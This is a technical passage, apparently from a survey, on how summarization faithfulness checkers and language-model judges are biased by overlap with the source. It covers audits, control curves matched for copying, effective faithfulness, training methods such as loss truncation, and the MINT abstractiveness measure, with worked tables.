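Durmus and colleagues then tested whether removing the shortcut helps. They trained a classifier on FactCC's artificial data, along with a second component that predicted density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. Training rewarded the classifier when that prediction failed, so it had to judge faithfulness with less information about copying. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with density. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people about which of two systems was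 more faithful.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful, less extractive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| New classifier, ordinary training | 78% | 28% |
| New classifier, density hidden | 85% | 59% |

The last two rows are the most informative because their classifiers differ only in the added component. Hiding density more than doubled accuracy among the faithful, less extractive systems, although 59% is not much better than guessing. The label "less extractive" is also loose, because the group includes any system with a density below 30, while news summaries that people write in their own words have a density of 2 or 3.

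Godbole and Jia tested five newer checkers on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They sorted the claims by the share of two-word sequences that also occur in the source (100% minus the percentage of novel 2-grams). In summarization and long-form question answering, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. All five also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low.

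Their error rates show a similar pattern on summaries from CNN/DailyMail, where systems copy heavily, and XSum, where they reword almost everything.

| Checker | Unsupported, wrongly accepted: CNN/DailyMail | Unsupported, wrongly accepted: XSum | Supported, wrongly rejected: CNN/DailyMail | Supported, wrongly rejected: XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 71% | 21% | 2% | 28% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 70% | 25% | 6% | 28% |
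| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59% | 26% | 11% | 32% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 66% | 26% | 15% | 40% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 59% | 37% | 10% | 27% |

The checkers accept fewer summaries on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, whether or not the source supports them, as a checker that relied on overlap would. If reworded summaries were just harder to judge, the checkers would make more errors of both kinds on XSum. But the datasets differ in other ways. The CNN/DailyMail claims are whole summaries of about three sentences, in which a single error is easier to miss, and the percentages suggest that only about 60 of these claims were unsupported.

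Sorting existing claims by their overlap with the source has a similar weakness. An unsupported claim with high overlap is often a source sentence with one detail changed to be wrong, and a checker may miss that error even if it doesn't use overlap as a shortcut.

### Newer language-model judges

Evidence about newer language-model judges is thin, and much of it is indirect. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) took summaries with a known error and compared the effect of correcting the error by hand with the effect of leaving it in and adding a random sentence from the source. For most of the six checkers tested, the added sentence raised the score far too much, often by at least as much as the correction. Some of this may be arithmetic, since one more supported sentence raises an average taken over sentences, but a system could still exploit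 it.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a score, largely avoided this problem. It scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits. Its weakness was that it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source was a Wikipedia article altered to contain false facts, it scored a true summary that the article didn't support above one that the article did support in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles.

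Small edits that change the meaning are a harder test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model judges whether claims went further than their evidence, then made one small edit to each claim. Human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim go too far. The judges changed their verdict after 32% of those edits, and after 5.5% of edits to format, style or word order. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time. The judges missed most overstatements that kept nearly all of the original wording. The study did not test whether they would also miss the same overstatements in new wording.

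Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted errors such as calling the Taylor series a finite sum when it is infinite. On factual support, eight language models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a judge accepts every supported claim and no others. The published scores combine claims with high and low overlap. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines a different property, a passage's relevance to a query, and reports that the presence of the query's words in the passage strongly influences language models' ratings.

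Tests of paraphrased true claims are no more conclusive. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite summaries without changing their meaning. AlignScore, a trained checker, gave the paraphrased summaries of legal judgments much lower scores than the originals, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores barely changed. But the original summaries were already in their writers' own words, so paraphrasing may not have reduced their overlap with the source. The study also did not have people check every rewrite for changes in meaning.

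None of these studies tests a current judge on the same fact and the same error, each in both copied and reworded form, which would be a more direct test.

### Copied sentences that mislead

A checker that favours copied text also misses errors that copying causes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems in their 1,600 extractive summaries into five types, and one summary can have several of them.

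| Problem | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase points to the wrong thing | "That's why" follows the wrong remark about Everest | 3.9% |
| A pronoun or phrase has nothing clear to point to | A summary opens with "That's why" | 15.4% |
| Passages connect falsely | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| A connecting word lacks its context | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
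| The selection misleads in some other way | Readers may conclude that the wrong people won a steak-eating contest | 4.9% |

In the third example, the article says the climbers died trying to reach the summit. The summary suggests they died collecting rubbish, although every word in it comes from the article.

Checkers built for abstractive summaries rarely detect such problems. The correlation between their scores and the number of problem types people found was 0.11 for FactCC, 0.05 for DAE and 0.17 for QuestEval. FactCC checks one sentence at a time and DAE one grammatical link at a time. Everything inside a copied sentence matches the source, so these two tend to miss problems that arise between sentences.

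Zhang and colleagues built a checker, ExtEval, that compares what each pronoun refers to in the summary and in the source, flags connecting words that lack their context, and measures differences in sentiment. Its correlation with the human count was 0.54. When it flagged a pronoun or phrase as referring to the wrong thing, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it found fewer than half of all such errors.

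The risk depends on how a system chooses its sentences. Taking the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, because those sentences usually belong together. Systems that picked the sentences that best matched the reference summary caused the most problems, often by taking them from the middle of the article. A support checker should therefore read each copied sentence with its neighbours, in both the output and the source.

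### A four-cell audit

Researchers can measure a checker's bias directly by writing supported and unsupported claims at low and high overlap. The source sentence from the bridge example, "the city council voted on tuesday to close the river bridge for repairs until june", gives this set:

| | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | councillors have agreed to shut the crossing till june for maintenance | the city council voted on tuesday to close the river bridge for repairs till june |
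| Unsupported | councillors have agreed to shut the crossing after june for maintenance | the city council voted on tuesday to close the river bridge for repairs after june |

Both unsupported claims contain the same error. The supported copy also has one changed word, "till", in the same place as the error. Without that change, the supported copy would have a higher density than the unsupported one, and a checker could tell them apart by overlap alone. With it, both copies have a coverage of 0.93 and a density of 11.3. Both reworded claims have a coverage and density of 0.36.

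The audit then has five steps:

1. Sample passages from the kinds of sources the system will use.
2. Write four claims for each passage. Vary the errors to include wrong names and numbers, negations, missing hedges or conditions, and copied sentences whose new context changes their meaning.
3. Ask people to label the claims without telling them which ones are meant to be supported, and drop any on which they disagree.
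4. Run the checker with the same prompt, search step and acceptance threshold as in the real evaluation.
5. Calculate the share of supported claims wrongly rejected and of unsupported claims wrongly accepted, separately for low and high overlap.

Human labels matter even when an edit looks harmless. Chen and colleagues found that a model asked to pad sentences without changing their meaning added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. In 67% of cases in the first batch, most annotators judged that the padding had changed the claim. A larger audit also gives a more precise error rate. With 100 claims in a cell, an error rate of 20% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 claims the margin is about 4.

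An unbiased checker has similar error rates at low and high overlap. A checker that is just less accurate on paraphrase will reject more supported claims and accept more unsupported ones at low overlap. A checker that uses overlap as a shortcut will also reject more supported claims at low overlap, but it will accept more unsupported ones at high overlap.

The numbers below are invented to show how such a checker can create an apparent gain.

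| Invented checker | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims wrongly rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | 10% | 50% |
| Score when 80% of claims are supported | 66% | 86% |

Suppose that 80% of a system's claims are supported, whether it copies or rewords them, but the checker marks 66% of reworded claims and 86% of copied claims as supported. If the system rewords 80% of its claims and copies the other 20%, it scores 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 86% = 70%. A new version that rewords 20% and copies 80% scores 82%, a gain of 12 points, although it is no more faithful than the old one.

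The same checker can hide real progress. Suppose a third version goes back to rewording 80% of its claims, and 90% of its claims are now supported. It makes half as many unsupported claims as the second version but scores lower, at 76.5%, so choosing between the two by score would mean picking the worse system.

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true share of supported claims at each level of overlap:

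s = (score − b) / (a − b)

For the reworded claims in the table, this is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 80%. For the copied claims, (86 − 50) / (95 − 50) also gives 80%, so the apparent gain disappears.

Corrections are less reliable in practice, because error rates measured on one set of claims may not hold for another. Godbole and Jia estimated a checker's error rates from one system's labelled output and used them to correct the checker's scores for other systems, without separating claims by overlap. On one question-answering dataset, this halved the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised the error from 3.9 to 15.3 points. Researchers should therefore compare corrected scores with human labels on a sample from every system they want to rank.

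## Comparing a system with controls that copy as much

Human labels remove a checker's bias, but a system that copies more will still tend to score higher. To tell whether a system has become better at writing in its own words, researchers have to compare it with ordinary systems that copy as much as it does. Ladhak and colleagues developed a method that measures how faithful ordinary systems are at each level of copying, which gives a control curve. A system's effective faithfulness is its own score minus the curve's value at the same level of copying.

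### Building the control curve

The ordinary systems are all the same model, BART, trained on different parts of one dataset:

1. Compute the coverage of every reference summary in the training data.
2. Sort the examples by coverage and cut them into four groups of roughly equal size, called quartiles.
3. Train a separate copy of BART on each group. References that copy heavily teach the model to copy heavily, and nothing in the training aims at faithfulness.
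4. Have each model summarize a random sample of 200 articles. Three crowdworkers judge whether the article supports everything in a summary, and the summary's score is the share who say it does.
5. Plot each model's average faithfulness against its average coverage and join the points.
6. Measure a new system in the same way and see whether it lies above the line.

They also trained a baseline on all the data. The results for Gigaword headlines were:

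| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (references that copy least) | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Control 2 | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Control 3 | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Control 4 (references that copy most) | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| Baseline (all data) | 76.12 | 83.33 |

The curve flattens as coverage increases. Faithfulness rises by 0.74 points per point of coverage between the first two controls, but by only 0.19 between the last two. A system that rewords a lot can therefore gain much more faithfulness from extra copying than one that already copies most of its words.

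The second dataset, WikiHow, is harder to use because the published table of controls seems to have its two columns swapped. It lists the baseline's coverage as 88.28 and its faithfulness as 82.52, while the paper's table of oracle results has the same two numbers the other way round. As printed, the values put loss truncation, one of the methods tested, about 12 points above the curve. Swapping the columns back puts it below the curve, as the paper reports. The WikiHow groups also differ in length. References average 5.5 words and articles 92 in the group that copies most, compared with 7.6 and 51 in the group that copies least. Shorter summaries have fewer claims to get wrong, and longer articles match more words by chance. Lengths are nearly equal across the Gigaword groups, so the calculations below use Gigaword.

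### Two ways of training around bad references

The two published methods that Ladhak and colleagues tested both try to stop a model from learning the unsupported content in its training data.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the model's input. One headline said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, but the input, the article's first sentence, did not mention a day. Ordinary training minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference. This loss has no upper limit, so it becomes very large when the model gives a reference almost no probability. To keep the loss low, the model has to learn to add days of the week that the input does not mention.

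Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts. Loss truncation therefore skips the examples with the highest losses. The model first trains normally, because losses mean little at the start, and then keeps a running estimate of the cutoff that would exclude a chosen fraction of examples, which was 60% for Gigaword. Kang and Hashimoto combined this with a step that kept only likely outputs. Crowdworkers gave the resulting headlines an average factual accuracy rating of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary model's best headlines and 3.63 for human-written ones.

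Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, remove single words instead of whole examples. They run the DAE checker on the reference summaries and leave the words it flags out of the loss:

loss = −Σ Mᵢ × log p(wordᵢ | article, earlier words)

where Mᵢ is 0 for a flagged word and 1 for any other. Suppose the reference for the bridge article were "council shuts river bridge over safety fears". If the checker flagged "safety fears", the model would still learn from the other five words. On 50 XSum articles, seven annotators per summary judged 46.5% of the outputs factual on average, compared with 39.1% for loss truncation and 37.4% for ordinary training.

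Either method could unintentionally increase copying. Headlines that are easy to predict probably reuse more of the article's words, so dropping those that are hard to predict makes the training data more extractive. The best version of the DAE checker found 84% of the unsupported words in a human-labelled test set, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. If many of those were paraphrases, masking them would also remove examples of rewording.

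### Working out effective faithfulness

In the tests by Ladhak and colleagues, loss truncation had a coverage of 79.55 on Gigaword, which lies between controls 3 and 4. Linear interpolation gives the control's faithfulness at that point:

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.78

Loss truncation scored 87.17, so its effective faithfulness is 87.17 − 87.78, or about −0.6. Someone could match the interpolated faithfulness of 87.78 at the same coverage, on average, by using control 4 for a random 44% of articles and control 3 for the rest.

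| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at same coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |

Both methods beat the baseline but also copy more, and neither beats a control that copies as much. On WikiHow, DAE-based training scored above the curve, but the margin is only about 0.3 points once the swapped columns are corrected.

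### Did copying cause the gains?

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements come mainly from more extractive output, but their numbers support a weaker claim. Loss truncation gained 3.84 points over the baseline. Moving along the control curve from the baseline's coverage to loss truncation's adds only about 0.6 points, from 87.14 to 87.78. The other 3.2 points come from closing most of the gap between the baseline and the curve. For DAE-based training, the same movement along the curve accounts for about 0.4 of the 3.0 points gained.

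The results therefore show that these methods do no better than a more extractive control, but not that copying caused the gains. A baseline that had only moved along a line of the same slope would have reached about 84.0, not 87.2.

One likely reason the baseline was so far below the curve is that sorting references by coverage also sorts them by how well the article supports them. A headline with an invented "Thursday" contains a word that the article lacks, which lowers its coverage, so such headlines tend to end up in the lower groups. Controls 3 and 4 then learn from cleaner references than the baseline does, even though nobody selected those references for faithfulness. Loss truncation and DAE-based training clean the data by other means. If this explanation is right, these two methods removed bad references about as well as discarding the low-coverage half of the data would have.

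Another possible explanation is that the baseline copies unevenly. Because the curve flattens, a system that copies almost everything on some articles and little on others will be less faithful than one that copies evenly with the same average. A random mixture of controls 1 and 4 with the baseline's coverage would score about 84.1, three points below the curve and close to the baseline's 83.3. If the baseline copied that unevenly and the new methods copy more evenly, changes in copying would account for more of the gain than average coverage suggests. Plotting the coverage of individual summaries would help distinguish the two explanations, though both may be partly true.

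Sampling error makes all of these differences uncertain. For a score near 87%, the standard error is about 1.4 points if the 600 judgements are independent and 2.4 if the three judges of each summary always agree. The controls' scores also have sampling error, so the standard error of an effective faithfulness value is roughly 2 to 3 points, or somewhat less when every system summarizes the same articles. The values of −0.6 and −1.2 therefore can't be distinguished from zero, and even the 3.84-point gain over the baseline is one to two standard errors.

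### Choosing among the controls' summaries

A system can beat the curve without any new way of writing, if it chooses well among summaries that the controls have already written. Ladhak and colleagues first tested how far this could go with oracles, which are hypothetical systems that see the human judgements before they choose. They tried three rules:

- **Baseline, corrected:** keep the baseline's summary if at least two of the three judges found it faithful, and otherwise take one from a more extractive control.
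- **Baseline, more abstractive where possible:** as above, but when the baseline's summary is faithful, replace it with one from a more abstractive control if that is faithful too.
- **Best of four:** from the four controls' summaries, take the most faithful one that is also the most abstractive.

They then trained a selector to make the choice without seeing the judgements. It is the FactCC checker, trained further on the human labels for the controls' summaries of the 200 articles. The extra training was necessary because the original FactCC did not transfer well to this data. For each article, the selector scores the four summaries and picks the most abstractive one whose score passes a threshold. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the articles into ten parts and choosing summaries for each part with a selector trained on the other nine.

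One version, Selector-ROC, uses a threshold that balances accepting faithful summaries against accepting unfaithful ones. Other versions set the threshold with an F-score whose parameter β controls how much weight goes to avoiding unfaithful summaries. A smaller β makes the selector stricter, so it picks more extractive summaries.

| Choice rule (Gigaword) | Coverage | Faithfulness | Effective faithfulness |
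|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: baseline, corrected | 77.74 | 89.57 | +2.1 |
| Oracle: baseline, more abstractive where possible | 61.87 | 90.67 | +10.5 |
| Oracle: best of four | 63.55 | 98.00 | +16.9 |
| Selector-ROC | 64.58 | 84.17 | +2.5 |
| Selector, β = 0.2 | 68.38 | 86.00 | +2.2 |
| Selector, β = 0.1 | 79.92 | 88.00 | +0.1 |

The best-of-four oracle shows that for nearly every article, at least one control produced a summary that the judges accepted, often an abstractive one. Its 98% is too optimistic as a target, though, because the same judgements are used both to choose and to score the summaries. If judges carelessly accept an unfaithful summary, the oracle may select it because of that mistake and then count it as faithful.

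Selector-ROC is slightly more faithful than the baseline while copying much less (64.58 against 76.12). A real improvement in abstraction should produce this pattern. Mixing the controls at random can't produce it, since that gives a point on or below the curve. But the margin of 2.5 points is again about the size of the standard error, and it would take roughly 500 to 1,400 articles for a margin that size to be twice the standard error. The advantage also depends on how much copying the selector is allowed. With β = 0.1, it copies about as much as loss truncation and has almost no lead over the controls.

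Unlike the other systems, the selector runs four summarizers for each article and learns from about 800 human-labeled summaries. Loss truncation needs no such labels. A company choosing a method would have to consider these extra requirements, but they don't affect where the selector falls relative to the curve.

### What the method needs

The training references must vary in how much they copy. If they all copy about equally, the four groups will produce four similar models and the curve will cover only a narrow range. The researcher must also be able to retrain the model. Retraining BART, which has 406 million parameters, took only about three hours per model on one graphics processor. But few people can retrain a leading language model, and its training data aren't organized into pairs of articles and summaries.

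Coverage has to measure copying fairly for the task. It does for an eight-word headline, but for longer texts the controls should also match the system in density and length.

A control curve also provides no measured baseline for systems outside its range. On WikiHow, with the columns swapped back, the most abstractive version of the selector had a coverage of 64.24, below the lowest control at 67.82, so judging it would require extending the curve past the last measured point.

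### Controls for a current language model

With a language model that follows instructions, prompts can take the place of retraining. The same model answers the same questions from the same sources several times, with a different instruction about copying each time:

1. Use only unchanged sentences from the sources.
2. Use source sentences, but shorten and join them.
3. Keep the key phrases and reword the rest.
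4. Reword everything except names, numbers and technical terms.
5. Give no instruction about copying.

The last version shows what the model does by default. It also guards against a weak control, because a model prompted to reword everything may make mistakes it would otherwise avoid, and any new system would then look good by comparison. All five prompts should specify the same length and include the same instruction, if any, to stay faithful to the sources.

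The instructions should be concrete. *One Arrow, Many Targets* (2024) includes a sample prompt for a summary that is "normal in extractiveness". The prompt defines extractiveness as the degree of exact copying but doesn't specify how much copying is normal.

Models often miss even an exact target for copying. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, asked models for summaries in which 85%, 90% or 100% of the words came from the source, and allowed an error of five points. They showed each failed summary to the model again and let it retry for up to 20 rounds. On news articles, GPT-4o still failed in 39% of cases and Llama3-70B in 50%. On meeting transcripts, GPT-4o failed in 77%. When the prompt also gave steps for measuring copying and made the model explain its mistake, GPT-4o's failure rate fell to zero on news and 17%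 on meetings.

Controlling both copying and length is harder because changing one disturbs the other. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, adjusted one property at a time and searched for the best order. For news summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the average error against the copying target from 8.0 points to 4.5, and against the length target from 10.9 to 4.8.

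Researchers should therefore plot each control at the level of copying it actually reached. On the steep part of the Gigaword curve, missing the target coverage by 4.5 points corresponds to about 3.3 points of faithfulness, which is more than the selector's lead. They should also keep the summaries that miss their target, because the articles they come from may be unusual and dropping them would change the sample.

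The right prompt for the reworded versions depends on what the comparison is meant to test. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 reword its quoted answers without seeing the sources again, so the differences between versions show the effect of rewording. A system that writes directly from its sources also selects which facts to include, so its controls should too.

If the goal is to test whether a new training method helped, the controls should come from the model as it was before that training. If the goal is to compare two different models, each needs its own curve, and the model whose curve is higher at the level of copying the task calls for is better at rewording.

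### Comparisons of current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have built a full control curve for current language models, which may well have a flatter curve than BART. *UniSumEval* (2024) collected human judgements of more than 8,000 summary sentences from nine systems, on texts chosen because they tend to provoke unsupported content. BART's summaries were 84.1% faithful on average. GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 scored between 96.2% and 97.4%, and the study found no statistical relationship between faithfulness and abstractiveness among their summaries. With so few errors, a relationship would be hard to detect. These models are also several generations old, and faithfulness might again fall as abstractiveness rises on a harder task than summarizing one text.

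Ordinary comparisons of newer models do not control for how much each model copies. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific abstracts and found that all the language models used fewer novel n-grams than human researchers. The models also differed, with Llama 4 and gpt-oss the most abstractive. Raw faithfulness scores for such a group would partly reflect how much each model copies.

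Papers still introduce new methods without a control that copies as much. *BLooP* (2026) steers a language model towards the wording of its source as it writes, and reports better faithfulness in human and automatic evaluations, with no loss of readability. In one test with a Llama model, the output contained 2.0% of the reference summaries' novel words, down from 4.0% without the method. The paper describes this as a favourable trade. Prompting the same Llama model to copy as much would show whether the method improves faithfulness more than the extra copying alone does.

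Pham and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison by scoring the sentences a model writes itself separately from those it copies. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in exact matches of five or more words. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets, before any special training, with another language model as the judge.

| Model | Words copied | Own sentences unsupported |
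|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 24.9% |

The models that copy more are also less faithful when they use their own words, so a single faithfulness score for all sentences would understate the gap between the Llama and Qwen models in the sentences they don't copy.

Separate scores also give a simple control. Let *w* be the share of a model's own sentences that are supported, *c* the share of its copied sentences that are supported, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied. Then

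score = w + ρ × (c − w)

If *w* and *c* stay fixed, the score rises in a straight line as the model copies more. Any gain beyond that line must come from a change in *w* or *c*.

Pham and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Qwen3.5-9B to prefer better-supported answers. The model's score on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, rose from 87.1% to 94.6%, while the share of copied words rose from 39% to 53%. Before training, the model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as its copied ones. If the share of copied words approximates the share of copied sentences, the gap between *c* and *w* was about 13 points, and the extra copying would account for only about 2 of the 7.5 points gained. The rest did not necessarily come from better writing, because the answers also shrank from 74 words to 56, and a model can raise *w* by leaving out its riskier sentences.

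They then repeated the training with pairs of answers that copied nearly equal amounts. The score rose less, to 90.4%, but the share of copied words still rose to 45%. Matching the training pairs on copying does not guarantee that the outputs will match, so researchers have to measure copying in the trained model's outputs.

Comparing only the sentences that models write themselves can mislead, because models differ in which sentences they copy. A model that copies the difficult facts leaves itself easier ones to put in its own words. A control curve avoids this problem. Worledge and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of quotations to reword, and giving every model the same set would also remove the difference.

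## Adjusting scores when no control can be trained

A control curve requires several versions of a system that copy different amounts. Researchers who can't retrain a model can still create these versions by changing its decoding method. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Abstractiveness-Factuality Tradeoff With Nonlinear Abstractiveness Constraints*, did this with BART, producing summaries at several levels of copying from a single trained model. They also proposed a single score that combines faithfulness and abstractiveness. This score is easier to use than a control curve, but it can rise when a system has become less faithful and no better at writing.

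### Changing how much a model copies as it writes

A summarizer gives every possible next word a probability. Decoding, the procedure that picks the words, normally looks for the summary with the highest overall probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiply that probability by a discount for each fragment copied from the source. For a fragment of *n* words, the discount is

2^(−n²/h²)

where *h* is the length at which the discount equals one half. With *h* = 4, a four-word fragment halves the summary's probability and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Ten copied words in one piece divide it by about 76, but ten copied words in separate places divide it by only about 1.5. The model can therefore keep names and technical terms while avoiding long copied passages.

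When a summary has several fragments, the exponents add up, so the total discount depends on the sum of the squared fragment lengths. The method therefore in effect penalizes density. On CNN/DailyMail, average density fell from 20.3 without the discount to 6.4 with *h* = 4 and 3.4 with *h* = 2.

Whenever a candidate word would lengthen a copied fragment, the program multiplies the word's probability by the ratio of the discount for the longer fragment to the discount for the current one. With *h* = 4, the second word of a fragment keeps 88% of its probability and the eighth keeps 52%. To increase copying, the researchers divide by the discount instead, which turns it into a reward.

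A mild discount did little harm, although forcing a model away from its preferred wording could spoil the text. With *h* = 4, ROUGE scores hardly changed. On CNN/DailyMail, raters found the discounted summary more informative 46.5% of the time and the ordinary one 36.5%. On the other datasets, the ratings were mixed or slightly favoured the ordinary summaries.

### Measuring abstractiveness with MINT

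To put abstractiveness on the same scale as faithfulness, Dreyer and colleagues needed a measure that runs from 0 to 100%, which density does not. Their measure is

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

Each *pₙ* is the share of the summary's *n*-grams that occur in the source. The last component, *lcsr*, is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the summary's length. It detects copying even when a few swapped words break it up. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so small values lower it sharply.

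For text A ("the council voted to close the river bridge until june"), the components are 1.00, 0.67, 0.38, 0.29 and 1.00. Their harmonic mean is 0.52, so MINT is 48%. Text B, which says that the bridge "will shut", has a MINT of 60%. Text C shares no 4-gram with the source, which would make the harmonic mean zero. To prevent this, the authors smooth the counts by averaging each one with its neighbours. The figures for A and B are unsmoothed.

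Text A scores 48% without any new words because its deletions break up the longer *n*-grams. "50% abstractive" on this scale therefore doesn't mean that half the words are new. The effect is strong in A because the text is short. A long summary with only three cuts would score much lower.

Researchers have not settled on MINT or any other measure. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose one based on the cube of the share of new words. They divide a summary's value by the reference's and treat a ratio above 2 as a sign of high hallucination risk. On CNN/DailyMail, this flagged 22 of 50 summaries by one model. Nobody checked whether those summaries were unfaithful, so the result shows only that they reworded more than the references did.

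### The trend line and the score at 50%

Dreyer and colleagues trained one BART model on CNN/DailyMail, one on XSum and two on Multi-News, a dataset in which each summary covers a cluster of news articles. One Multi-News model took the first 500 words of each cluster as input, and the other took the first 800. Running the four models with different discounts and rewards produced 17 settings. The 2021 version of the study included human judgements of 150 summaries per setting, and the 2023 version included judgements of 600.

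Three crowdworkers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary, with the rest of the summary shown as context. From the source, they saw only the nine sentences most similar to the chosen sentence. This could lower the scores of reworded sentences, because evidence for them is harder to find automatically. But professional news editors had already judged seven sets of summaries against the full sources, and the two groups' faithfulness rates correlated at 0.88.

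For each model, the researchers plotted faithfulness against MINT and fitted a straight line. The model's F@50 is the line's value at a MINT of 50%. The table gives the 2021 measurements, with MINT before the slash and the percentage judged faithful after it. The last column is the slope of a line fitted to these points.

| Model | Copying rewarded | No change | Discount, h = 4 | Discount, h = 2 | F@50 | Faithfulness lost per point of MINT |
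|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 11.2 / 94.0 | 19.6 / 88.7 | 44.3 / 83.3 | 68.2 / 76.0 | 81.3 | 0.30 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 35.0 / 80.7 | 46.3 / 73.3 | 59.6 / 60.7 | 70.5 / 60.0 | 70.5 | 0.63 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 28.8 / 80.0 | 38.4 / 82.7 | 50.7 / 68.7 | 64.4 / 61.3 | 70.5 | 0.60 |
| XSum | 56.8 / 50.7 and 74.6 / 42.0 | 80.6 / 41.3 | 84.0 / 41.3 | 88.0 / 39.3 | 52.6 | 0.36 |

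With 600 judgements per setting, F@50 was 84.4 for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7 for the XSum model, so a gap of nearly 30 points remained. The XSum value is an extrapolation, because even the strongest reward for copying left that model above 50% MINT. It also depends heavily on one setting, since without the leftmost XSum point, the 2021 line would reach only about 47 at 50% MINT.

The gap doesn't depend on the extrapolation, though. The CNN/DailyMail model reworded more at a MINT of 68 than the XSum model did at 57, yet it was still 25 points more faithful, so copying can't explain the gap. Since both models are BART, the unsupported references in XSum are a likely cause, but the models also summarize different articles at different lengths.

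The Multi-News models show how a trend line can remove an apparent difference. Without any discount, the 800-word model scored more than nine points higher on faithfulness than the 500-word one, but their trend lines nearly coincide. The 800-word model's output was simply more extractive. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the 500-word model's output contains more invented facts because its training summaries more often mention facts from the truncated part of the articles.

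Cutting the source also changes MINT scores, as it does coverage. The human-written Multi-News summaries have a MINT of 72.8% against 800-word sources and 78.2% against 500-word ones. Researchers should therefore measure every system against the same source text, even if some systems read only part of it.

Drawing a trend line requires access to next-word probabilities, which open-weight models provide. *BLooP*, for example, adds a constant to the score of any word that would continue a two-word sequence from the source. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant is 3, which multiplies the word's probability relative to unboosted words by about 20. *BLooP* uses one constant for each model, but running several, including negative ones, would give each model a trend line.

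### A score that combines both

The second tool needs only one set of outputs. Dreyer and colleagues calculate

combined score = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3

They give faithfulness twice the weight because unfaithful text can do serious harm. A system that loses one point of faithfulness must gain two points of MINT to keep the same score.

In the published results for CNN/DailyMail, switching the same trained model from ordinary decoding to a strong discount raised its score from 66.7 to 74.7, even though the share of sentences that humans judged faithful fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. The formula implies that MINT rose from about 18 to 71, which added 17.7 points to the score, while the lower faithfulness took away 9.7.

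A stronger discount, which produces more rewording, raises the score if faithfulness falls by less than half a point per point of MINT along the system's trend line, as it does on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On Multi-News faithfulness falls faster, and the strongest discount gives a lower score than rewarding copying does. No single weight would solve this across datasets, because keeping the score level along the trend line would require weighting faithfulness about 3.4 times as much as MINT on CNN/DailyMail and about 1.6 times as much on Multi-News. Choosing the right weight requires the trend line, and once the line is known, the score is unnecessary.

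The score doesn't reliably penalize copying either. A program that copies the opening sentences of every article has a MINT of 0. If all its output is faithful, it scores 200 / 3 = 66.7, the same as BART with ordinary decoding.

Dreyer and colleagues defend the combination by analogy with precision and recall. A search engine's precision is the share of its results that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant documents it finds. Returning everything gives perfect recall but poor precision, so researchers often average the two and accept that the average can rise when one falls. A summarizer can likewise get perfect faithfulness by copying.

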